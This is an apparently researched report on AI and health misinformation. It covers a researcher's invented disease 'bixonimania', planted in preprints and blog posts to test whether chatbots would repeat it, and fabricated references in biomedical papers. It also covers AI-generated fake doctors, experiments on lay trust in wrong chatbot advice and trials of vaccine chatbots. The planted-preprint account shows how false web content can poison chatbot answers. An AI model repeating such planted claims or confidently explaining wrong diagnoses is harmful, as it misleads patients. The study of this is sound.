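### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how false information gets into LLMs. It supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) in early 2024.

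The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. Their lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range for green to red, and sorts patients into skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs only from I to VI. But it has an abstract, tables, p-values and a result of 15% more pigmentation after four weeks, and anyone who skimmed only those parts might take it for a real study.

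In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini told users that blue light caused it. Osmanovic Thunström had planned the experiment around training data, but at the end of that month the first preprint was only days old and the blog posts only weeks old. Developers take much longer to train and release a model, so these answers probably came from retrieval.

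Some answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which assumes that the disease exists. Others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a chatbot given only the symptoms would start with conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. An ordinary patient with sore eyes was therefore unlikely to see it in a first answer.

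The disease then appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, reports on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. One sentence of its discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites a fake preprint. None of the study's measurements depended on that sentence. Osmanovic Thunström believes that researchers let AI tools compile the citations in such papers, but people also copied references they hadn't read long before LLMs existed.

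She also thinks the citation led chatbots to state more confidently that bixonimania was real, since they could now cite a peer-reviewed source. This is plausible because Omar found that models more readily accept claims written in clinical language, but nobody compared the same chatbot with and without the *Cureus* paper. If she is right, a false page can mislead a chatbot or a scientist, and the scientist's paper can then mislead other chatbots.

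*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and only after the journal *Nature* had asked about it. The retraction notice, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". That same month, a ChatGPT response to *Nature* described bixonimania as probably made up, but a few days later another response described it as real. On 10 April, three days after *Nature* published its story, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, which had been online for almost two years.

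People then distorted the story of the experiment. The newsletter aicentral describes a viral thread from May 2026 which said that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That figure is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. No one knows how many people heard of bixonimania from a chatbot or how many, if any, acted on it, and both numbers could be very small.

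### Invented references in medical papers

References made up by AI models have also appeared in medical papers and government reports. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* that is the first attempt to count fabricated references across biomedicine.

beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints the letter's account of its method. The researchers took almost 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in them, they checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed number. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record under that number. When the two didn't match, an LLM screened out formatting slips, and the researchers searched for the title in four databases. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four listed it.

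An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that it reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The "12-fold" rise in many headlines is in the number of fabricated references, not the number of papers containing them. That number rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

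CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references. In the worst example, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 checked references were fake, each attributed to real urologists. Review articles, which doctors often read instead of the original studies, had a 57% higher rate of fake references than other papers. That rate is per paper, so the difference may be largely because reviews usually have longer reference lists.

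*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure. The researchers checked 111 million references in three preprint collections and a sample of PubMed Central, the archive the *Lancet* team also used. Some references never match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how often that happened before LLMs and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27%, or about one reference in 370. The *Lancet* figures for the end of 2025 work out at roughly one in 7,700 of the references checked, about a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found.

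Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit could catch a fake reference only if a person or software had attached another paper's PubMed number to it. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own. The audit also didn't measure how many fakes it missed. Three reviewers checked a sample of its findings and confirmed 91% of them, so false alarms can't account for much of the rise. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if something else has changed since 2022, such as how often authors cite sources that the databases don't list.

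Software can badly miscount fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate of fabricated references in AI survey papers after finding that the software had garbled text from PDF files, joining identifiers to the next word and treating bits of tables as references. The *Lancet* audit used structured files, which avoids most of these errors, and Zhao and colleagues' baseline should remove errors that stayed constant over time.

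Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, point out that neither audit proves an LLM wrote any particular fake reference. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent them. Still, both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have started to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' data, papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references. LLMs are very likely the main cause of the rise, and some paper mills presumably use them.

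Peer review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the *Lancet* team did its audit, and that some of the fake citations have reached other articles and systematic reviews, which guideline writers rely on. Automatic checks would help, but they aren't accurate enough to use alone. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, and the one that caught the most fakes (32 of 33) also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references.

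Fabricated references would do more harm if AI systems learned and repeated them. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a follow-up study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 50 published passages that had each contained a fabricated reference, removed the reference, and asked 26 models without web search to supply the missing one. The models often invented references, but the titles bore little resemblance to those of the published fakes, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched.

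The growth in fake references appears to come mostly from models making new ones, with little copying from print. In the epidemic model, this means many starters and a low R. The test may understate copying, because some of the papers probably came out after the models' training ended, and a system with web search could find a fake that a model working from memory never learned. Bixonimania spread more easily than a typical fake reference because it had whole pages written about it, under a name that people could search for, whereas a fake reference is one line in a long list.

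### AI-made posts and impersonated doctors

Public posts are easier to collect than chats, but it is hard to tell which ones were made by AI. Most of what is known comes from deliberate searches for examples. In June 2025, CBS News reported more than 100 videos, mostly on TikTok and Instagram, in which AI-generated doctors gave advice or sold products. Some videos used the identities of real physicians, and some had millions of views.

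Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported hundreds more videos in December 2025, which sent viewers to a company selling supplements. Fourteen of them used the face and voice of David Taylor-Robinson, a child health specialist at the University of Liverpool. In one, the fake Taylor-Robinson talked about "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of the menopause that, like bixonimania, does not exist. The videos are disinformation, but a chatbot could pick up their advice and repeat it as an error.

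Neither investigation took a random sample, so neither can give AI's share of health videos, let alone its share of views. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, came closer to measuring AI's share in late 2025, when it opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown (21%) to be AI-generated. But those videos covered any subject, a new account has no viewing history and so may be shown different videos from an established one, and many AI-generated videos make no false claim. For health, researchers would need to sample videos in proportion to how often people watch them, then judge separately whether AI made each one and whether it is false. Without that, counts of fake doctors show how much is being produced, but not how much is watched, apart from view counts for a few of the most successful.

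### Whether supply or attention sets the limit

AI makes false content much cheaper to produce. Someone who once needed an actor, a studio and a day's work to make one video of a fake doctor can now make dozens in an afternoon, in several languages. The worry is that people will see and believe more false content as more is produced.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that adding more false content to the internet changes little. They pointed out that there was already far more of it than anyone could read, and that most people see little of it because what they consume depends on what they want and what platforms show them.

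The attention argument is strongest if AI adds posts of every kind, and weakest for a narrow campaign on one subject. Take the example with 100 starters and an R of 0.8, and suppose AI doubles the number of all posts, true and false, while people scroll for as long as before. Each post now gets half the views, so R falls to 0.4. The false claim has 200 starters but ends with about 333 sharers, fewer than the original 500. If AI instead doubles only the false posts, and these are a tiny part of what people scroll through, each post keeps nearly all its views and the total doubles to about 1,000.

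Evidence from before the AI boom suggests that attention plays a large part in how misleading claims spread. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand examined links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had marked as false got 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total. A single *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination reached about 55 million people. The story was accurate, but its headline suggested that the vaccine had caused his death, which nobody had established.

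The attention argument applies to posts competing in a feed, but an AI answer doesn't have to compete. The parent who asks about measles has already decided to read the reply, and an AI search summary appears above everything else on the page. Extra misinformation also matters more when there is little else to find on a topic. Nobody had written a rebuttal of thermometer leg before the video appeared, so a person or chatbot searching for it would have found mainly material from the people who invented it.

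The best available data on how exposure to false vaccine claims has changed come from KFF, which asks Americans whether they have heard particular claims. In May 2026, 66% had heard that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, and 46% had heard that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. Both figures have been fairly steady for several years. The share who had heard that the measles vaccine is riskier than the disease rose from 2024 to 2025 and then levelled off, at 29% in the latest poll. The share who had heard that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA fell from 45% in April 2025 to 36%. Use of AI for health grew sharply over roughly the same period.

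The poll is evidence against AI-made vaccine myths reaching large numbers of people who had never heard them. It is less informative about smaller effects. Someone who has heard the autism claim once gives the same answer as someone who hears it every day, so the poll would not detect a large rise in repetition. It would also not detect a new claim, because it covers four well-known ones that circulated before most people used chatbots.

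Belief can also change while exposure stays the same. The share of adults who called the claim about COVID-19 vaccine deaths "definitely false" fell from 47% in June 2023 to 39% in May 2026. Among people who used AI for health at least weekly, 35% thought the autism claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never did. The gap was larger for social media, at 37% of weekly users and 16% of non-users. Both links held when KFF controlled for age, ethnicity, education and party, but neither analysis controlled for the other habit. Some of the AI gap may therefore come from social media use. People who already doubt vaccines may also be more inclined to ask a chatbot than a doctor.

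## Whether people notice wrong AI health advice

A wrong answer is much less dangerous if the reader spots the mistake. KFF's polls asked people how confident they were that they could spot mistakes, but didn't test them. Several experiments have tested how people without medical training respond to AI answers. People may accept a wrong answer, or they may fail to get or use a right answer that the AI was able to give. Better models would make wrong answers rarer, but they wouldn't necessarily help people who leave out a symptom or ignore good advice.

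### Rating answers from doctors and from AI

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Four physicians checked the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% of them as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then recruited 300 people online for three experiments. Each person read ten questions with answers, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025.

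In the first experiment, people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Share of ratings that called it valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Willingness to follow it (out of 5) |
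|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Inaccurate AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance. In one printed example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which sounds careful and reasonable to a lay reader who doesn't know the cause.

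The 87% probably overstates how easily people accept false statements. An answer counted as low accuracy if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so some of these answers may have been incomplete or debatable. The doctors' answers were short forum posts, some of them clumsy, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI's text. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its answers averaged about 40 words. A current chatbot would make fewer mistakes but would usually write much more text supporting each one.

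Participants only imagined being the patient and reported what they would do. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure. Each of 385 people in Britain read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice from OpenAI's o3 model and chose again. People counted as relying on the advice if they first disagreed with it and then switched to it. This is still a choice on a screen, but it separates reliance from trust, and people can follow advice they don't much trust.

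People may also be more careful when they know the advice comes from a machine. In Shekar's third experiment, a label naming a doctor as the author made accurate AI answers seem more trustworthy, but had no such effect on inaccurate ones. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, describes experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. That evidence also comes mainly from stated intentions.

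### When readers do spot the mistake

Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more encouraging result in *But it sounded confident*. In August 2025 they showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the answers were wrong. Participants disagreed that these five were accurate in 58% of ratings, were neutral in 19% and agreed in 23%. They rated the ten accurate answers as accurate about 75% of the time.

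Only 11% of readers believed the wrong answer about heartburn, but 36% believed the one about headache with disturbed vision. Readers' trust in the answers did not vary significantly with their confidence in understanding health information or their past use of chatbots for medical advice. A confident or tentative tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects.

The design probably made the mistakes easier to notice. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers, whereas Shekar's study used errors a model made without being told to. Denecke and Gabarron's participants also read two accurate answers and one inaccurate answer to every health problem, so the wrong one could stand out by comparison. Someone using a chatbot normally sees one answer. Their rating scale had a neutral option, which Shekar's yes-or-no question lacked. The researchers, not clinicians,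 decided which answers were accurate.

The chatbot's apparent identity may matter too. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a test with ASHAs, the community health workers who visit households in India. They trusted 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot styled as a fellow worker and friend, but only 9.1% of the wrong advice from one styled as the health department. They still trusted 90.5% of the official chatbot's correct advice. The researchers think the official tone made the workers stop and reflect instead of routinely accepting the advice. A gap this large needs to be replicated, especially since 9.1% is one case in eleven and the counts may be that small.

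### Wrong advice with a convincing explanation

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which could help readers catch mistakes or make the mistakes more believable. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people who had no medical training. Participants judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI that was wrong on two of the 12.

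The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, all of which saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. One group saw nothing else. The other three groups each also got one addition, which was a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The gains and losses below are in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from them.

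| Help | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Accuracy at which the AI breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, gives the effects of written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%", which could mean percent or percentage points. The paper's averages show that they are percentage points. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the average change should be (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or 7.7 percentage points, which is the average the researchers report for written explanations.

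GPT-4V had to explain whatever the diagnostic AI predicted, so when the prediction was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong diagnosis. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, which are a real warning sign of melanoma. The explanations applied real criteria to faint or ambiguous features and rarely included invented ones, so a reader who checked the text against the photograph could easily find something that seemed to fit. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

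### How often the AI has to be right

If the AI is right with probability p, a written explanation changes a lay person's accuracy on average by

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

percentage points. This is zero when p = 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. (The rounded figures of 13 and 21 give 62%.) An AI that was right half the time would lower people's accuracy by about 4 points, and one that was right 95% of the time would raise it by nearly 12.

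These figures compare having the AI and its explanation with having no AI. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong, so adding it breaks even when the AI is right 58% of the time. The break-even point is nearly the same for all four kinds of help. Written explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them much better at telling when to follow it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but the extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was significant.

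Wrong AI advice lowers people's accuracy more than correct advice raises it, partly because people who are right 70% of the time on their own can gain at most 30 percentage points from a correct AI but can lose up to 70 from a wrong one. Someone who always copied the AI would break even if it was also right about 70% of the time. The actual break-even accuracy was lower, at 61%, perhaps because people rejected some of the AI's mistakes, or because the photographs it got wrong were also hard for people.

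The 61% also depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the two effects are fixed, but people might trust an AI less if it were wrong four times in ten instead of twice in twelve. The second is that every error matters equally. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which spares people worry and unnecessary appointments, whereas missing a melanoma can be fatal. If losing a correct judgement counts twice as much as gaining one, the break-even point rises to 76%.

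Nobody has shown that the figure applies to vaccines. A parent who knows that measles is dangerous starts with more relevant knowledge than someone looking at an unfamiliar mole, and may also have strong opinions. If the figure did apply, chatbots that answer well-known vaccine questions with almost no errors would be far above the threshold, but an AI search summary about an obscure treatment might not be.

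### Whether expertise protects people

People who are worse at recognising melanoma on their own may be more easily misled by AI. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and so wrong on both photographs it misjudged. Deferential participants had been right 65.8% of the time without the AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Some of that gap comes from the definition, because a person who is bad at recognising melanoma may get both photographs wrong without any influence from the AI.

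People who saw the AI's prediction before making their own judgement deferred to it more often, by about 8 points among lay people, though that difference was not statistically significant. A parent who asks a chatbot about a vaccine will often also read the answer before forming a view.

In a separate task, 153 primary care physicians typed in their diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. The AI's mistakes hardly changed their accuracy, which Columbia University describes as expertise acting as a firewall. But this task was much harder. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much. There is better evidence that experience helps in the results of 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

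Physicians can also rely on wrong AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they sometimes relied on it when it was wrong. When they saw the AI's suggestion first, written explanations raised the share who deferred to it by 19 percentage points.

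### Failing to get or use a right answer

People using an AI can fail to reach the right answer even when the AI is able to give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

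The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or, in the control group, anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used search engines or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

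People who used an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Familiarity with their tools may have helped people in the control group, who could choose their own.

The transcripts show that the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. About half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned one left it out of their final answer. More correct answers were lost this way than because the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition.

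Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the user's opening message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean said in Riddle (2026), *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Bean, only the first had written "the worst headache I've ever had".

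The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones from the chatbot's suggestions. This is the same weakness that Shekar and Xu found, since people who can't recognise a wrong suggestion can't reliably pick out the right one. One user explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

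The participants were acting out a scenario. A person with a real headache would know more about it but might also be frightened. Getting the right care matters more than naming the condition, and on that measure the models themselves were right only 56% of the time. A question about whether the measles vaccine is safe also needs much less back-and-forth than a set of symptoms, but people can still leave out important details. For example, a woman might ask whether the MMR vaccine is safe without thinking to mention that she is pregnant.

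### Whether newer models would do better

All three experiments used models that are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told Riddle that the company had since corrected some of the problems Bean and colleagues found in an earlier version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, partly to find those that miss important context or sound too confident.

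The objection is partly right, because newer models give fewer wrong answers and so people have fewer chances to accept one. But people have not become better at recognising a mistake, and a reader who has seen fifty correct answers may be less likely to question the next one. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

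Higher test scores can't settle whether people notice wrong advice, because they predicted users' results poorly in the British experiment. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and did poorly on different scenarios.

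In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models ask for information a patient has left out. In July 2026 they sent scripted messages from four imaginary patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The models did better once the messages revealed a danger, correcting the patient's unsafe plan in 8 of 9 cases.

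One patient wrote that they were vomiting and might have food poisoning. All three models suggested home care and listed warning signs without asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening. When the researchers told the models to ask questions before giving advice, none of the 12 first replies suggested home care. Even then, only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

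Hua and colleagues ran each conversation once and used no human participants, so their test cannot show whether people now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine. It suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix. Patients often don't know which facts matter, and they have to guess less when the chatbot starts with questions about those facts.

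## What talking to AI does to vaccination intentions and uptake

Researchers have tested several chatbots that give accurate answers about vaccines in randomised trials. These trials show roughly how far a conversation can move a vaccination decision, which helps in judging how much damage a wrong answer might do. Researchers have hardly tested inaccurate chatbots, so the evidence on false answers comes mostly from experiments with social media posts and conspiracy theories.

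### A chatbot against an official web page

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not received it. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

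About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes on official material (589 to 680 words) from their country's health service or agency. The other two groups chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. The model wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three sentences per message for the other. A clinician reviewed 50 of the chatbots' more evidence-heavy responses and found them all accurate.

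The table gives each group's lead over the parents who saw no message, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

At first, the official material did about as well as the usual-style chatbot and significantly better than the one that wrote short messages. After 45 days, parents who read the material had average intentions 2 to 3 points higher than those who used a chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' university when *JAMA Network Open* published the trial, reports this as a real difference, but it is safer to conclude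 that the chatbots showed no advantage.

Parents might not spend three minutes on an official page unless required to, so the trial may overstate the effect of the written material. They chose to spend about 70 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the page. However, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the second survey but never answered the main question, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, and those estimates are reliable only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed.

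### What the effect sizes mean

Researchers often report such results as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of how much people vary:

d = difference between the group averages / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Immediately after the session, d was 0.53 for the official material, 0.48 for the usual-style chatbot and 0.33 for the short-message one. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.53 would mean that, about 65% of the time, a parent who read the official material had a higher intention to vaccinate than a similar parent who saw nothing, compared with 50% if the material had no effect.

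The value of d depends on which standard deviation is used. Sehgal and colleagues used the variation that remained after allowing for each parent's starting score, about 25 points, which gives 13.5 / 25.4 = 0.53. Dividing by the variation in the starting scores themselves, about 34 points, would have given 0.39. Comparing d between trials that calculated it differently is therefore risky. Changes in d can also mislead within one trial. The material's lead fell by a little over half in 45 days, from 13.5 points to 5.9, but its d fell by two-thirds, to 0.17, because parents' answers had become more spread out.

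### A trial that counted appointments

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, reported a much more striking result from China. They randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to either a chatbot or the usual local vaccine promotion, and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot classes had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other classes.

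Most of those parents had only booked an appointment. In the chatbot group, 17 girls (1.3%) had received the vaccine, compared with one girl (0.1%) in the control group. At these rates, researchers would have to offer the chatbot to about 19 families to get one more vaccination or booking, but to about 80 to get one more vaccination within the fortnight. Hou and colleagues had a good reason to count appointments, because most parents wanted the nine-strain vaccine, which was scarce and often involved a wait of six months or more. But they checked vaccinations against official records and relied on parents' own reports for bookings. Parents knew which group they were in, and some may have reported a booking because they thought the researchers hoped for one.

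The chatbot used GPT-4 and retrieved information from a database of material from Chinese health authorities, including clinic locations and how to book. Coordinators sent parents the link every four days, which also served as a reminder. The main comparison was intention-to-treat, so it estimated the effect of offering the chatbot and included parents who may never have opened it. The researchers could match 1,051 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group to a real conversation. Of these confirmed users, 6.6% vaccinated or booked, compared with 9.5% of the other 243, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

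Some of those 243 probably did use the chatbot, either with details that didn't match or through a relative. Even so, the trial can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the reminders. Parents who used the chatbot most were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book as those who used it less, but parents who were already keen to vaccinate would probably both use it more and book more.

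Hou and colleagues also found that 49.1% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine during the fortnight, compared with 17.6% of the control group. If a chatbot leads parents to consult a nurse or doctor, that professional may catch the chatbot's mistakes.

### Trials in Hong Kong

The largest effect on uptake came from a scripted chatbot with no LLM. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, analysed data from 610 adults in Hong Kong who were from Pakistan, India or Nepal and had not received a flu or COVID-19 vaccine in the past year. Half got an app with the chatbot, and the rest went on a waiting list for it. The app helped people find a vaccination centre and book, sent reminders, and let them contact a trained research assistant.

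Three months after the programme, 68.0% of the app group had had a flu vaccine, compared with 2.0% of those on the waiting list. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers randomised whole groups from a handful of community organisations. Immediately after the programme, flu vaccination was 44 times as common in the app group (95% confidence interval 8 to 255). Wong and colleagues cite another Hong Kong trial, among people aged 65 and over, in which the chatbot mainly sent health promotion videos over WhatsApp. The gap there was smaller, at 50.5% against 35.5%.

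COVID-19 vaccination hardly changed in Wong's trial, reaching 2.3% in the app group and 0.7% in the waiting-list group, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants, app and reminders were the same, so practical help cannot be enough on its own. Hong Kong had lifted its pandemic restrictions by the time of the trial, and people may have seen less need for another dose.

A third Hong Kong trial focused on attitudes. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 177 adults who had avoided COVID-19 vaccination or had accepted it only because of a mandate. One group took five weekly lessons and discussed them with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people explore their mixed feelings about a change. The other group received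 weekly links to government web pages.

Vaccine hesitancy, which Li and colleagues chose as their main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot group did report more readiness to have the vaccine (d = 0.52) and more trust in the government's vaccine information (d = 0.54). These results are weaker evidence because they were secondary outcomes, each measured with a single question, and the researchers removed some outlying scores before the analysis.

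### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Compared with | Contact with the chatbot | Practical help | Effect on uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | No message, or official material | One chat of at least three minutes | Booking link, US only | None detected in 45 days |
| Hou and colleagues | Usual promotion | Two weeks' access, with reminders | Clinic and booking information | Vaccinated: 1.3% against 0.1%; booked: 5.8% against 1.7% |
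| Wong and colleagues | Waiting list | About nine sessions of eight minutes | Help with booking, reminders, staff to contact | Flu: 68.0% against 2.0%; COVID-19: not significant |
| Li and colleagues | Links to official pages | Five weekly lessons | None reported | Not measured |

If Sehgal and colleagues had not included the official material as a comparison, their chatbots would have looked effective, at least on the day. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the study's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, told Penn Engineering. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot outperformed a CDC brochure. But parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured intentions in the same session, before any effect could fade.

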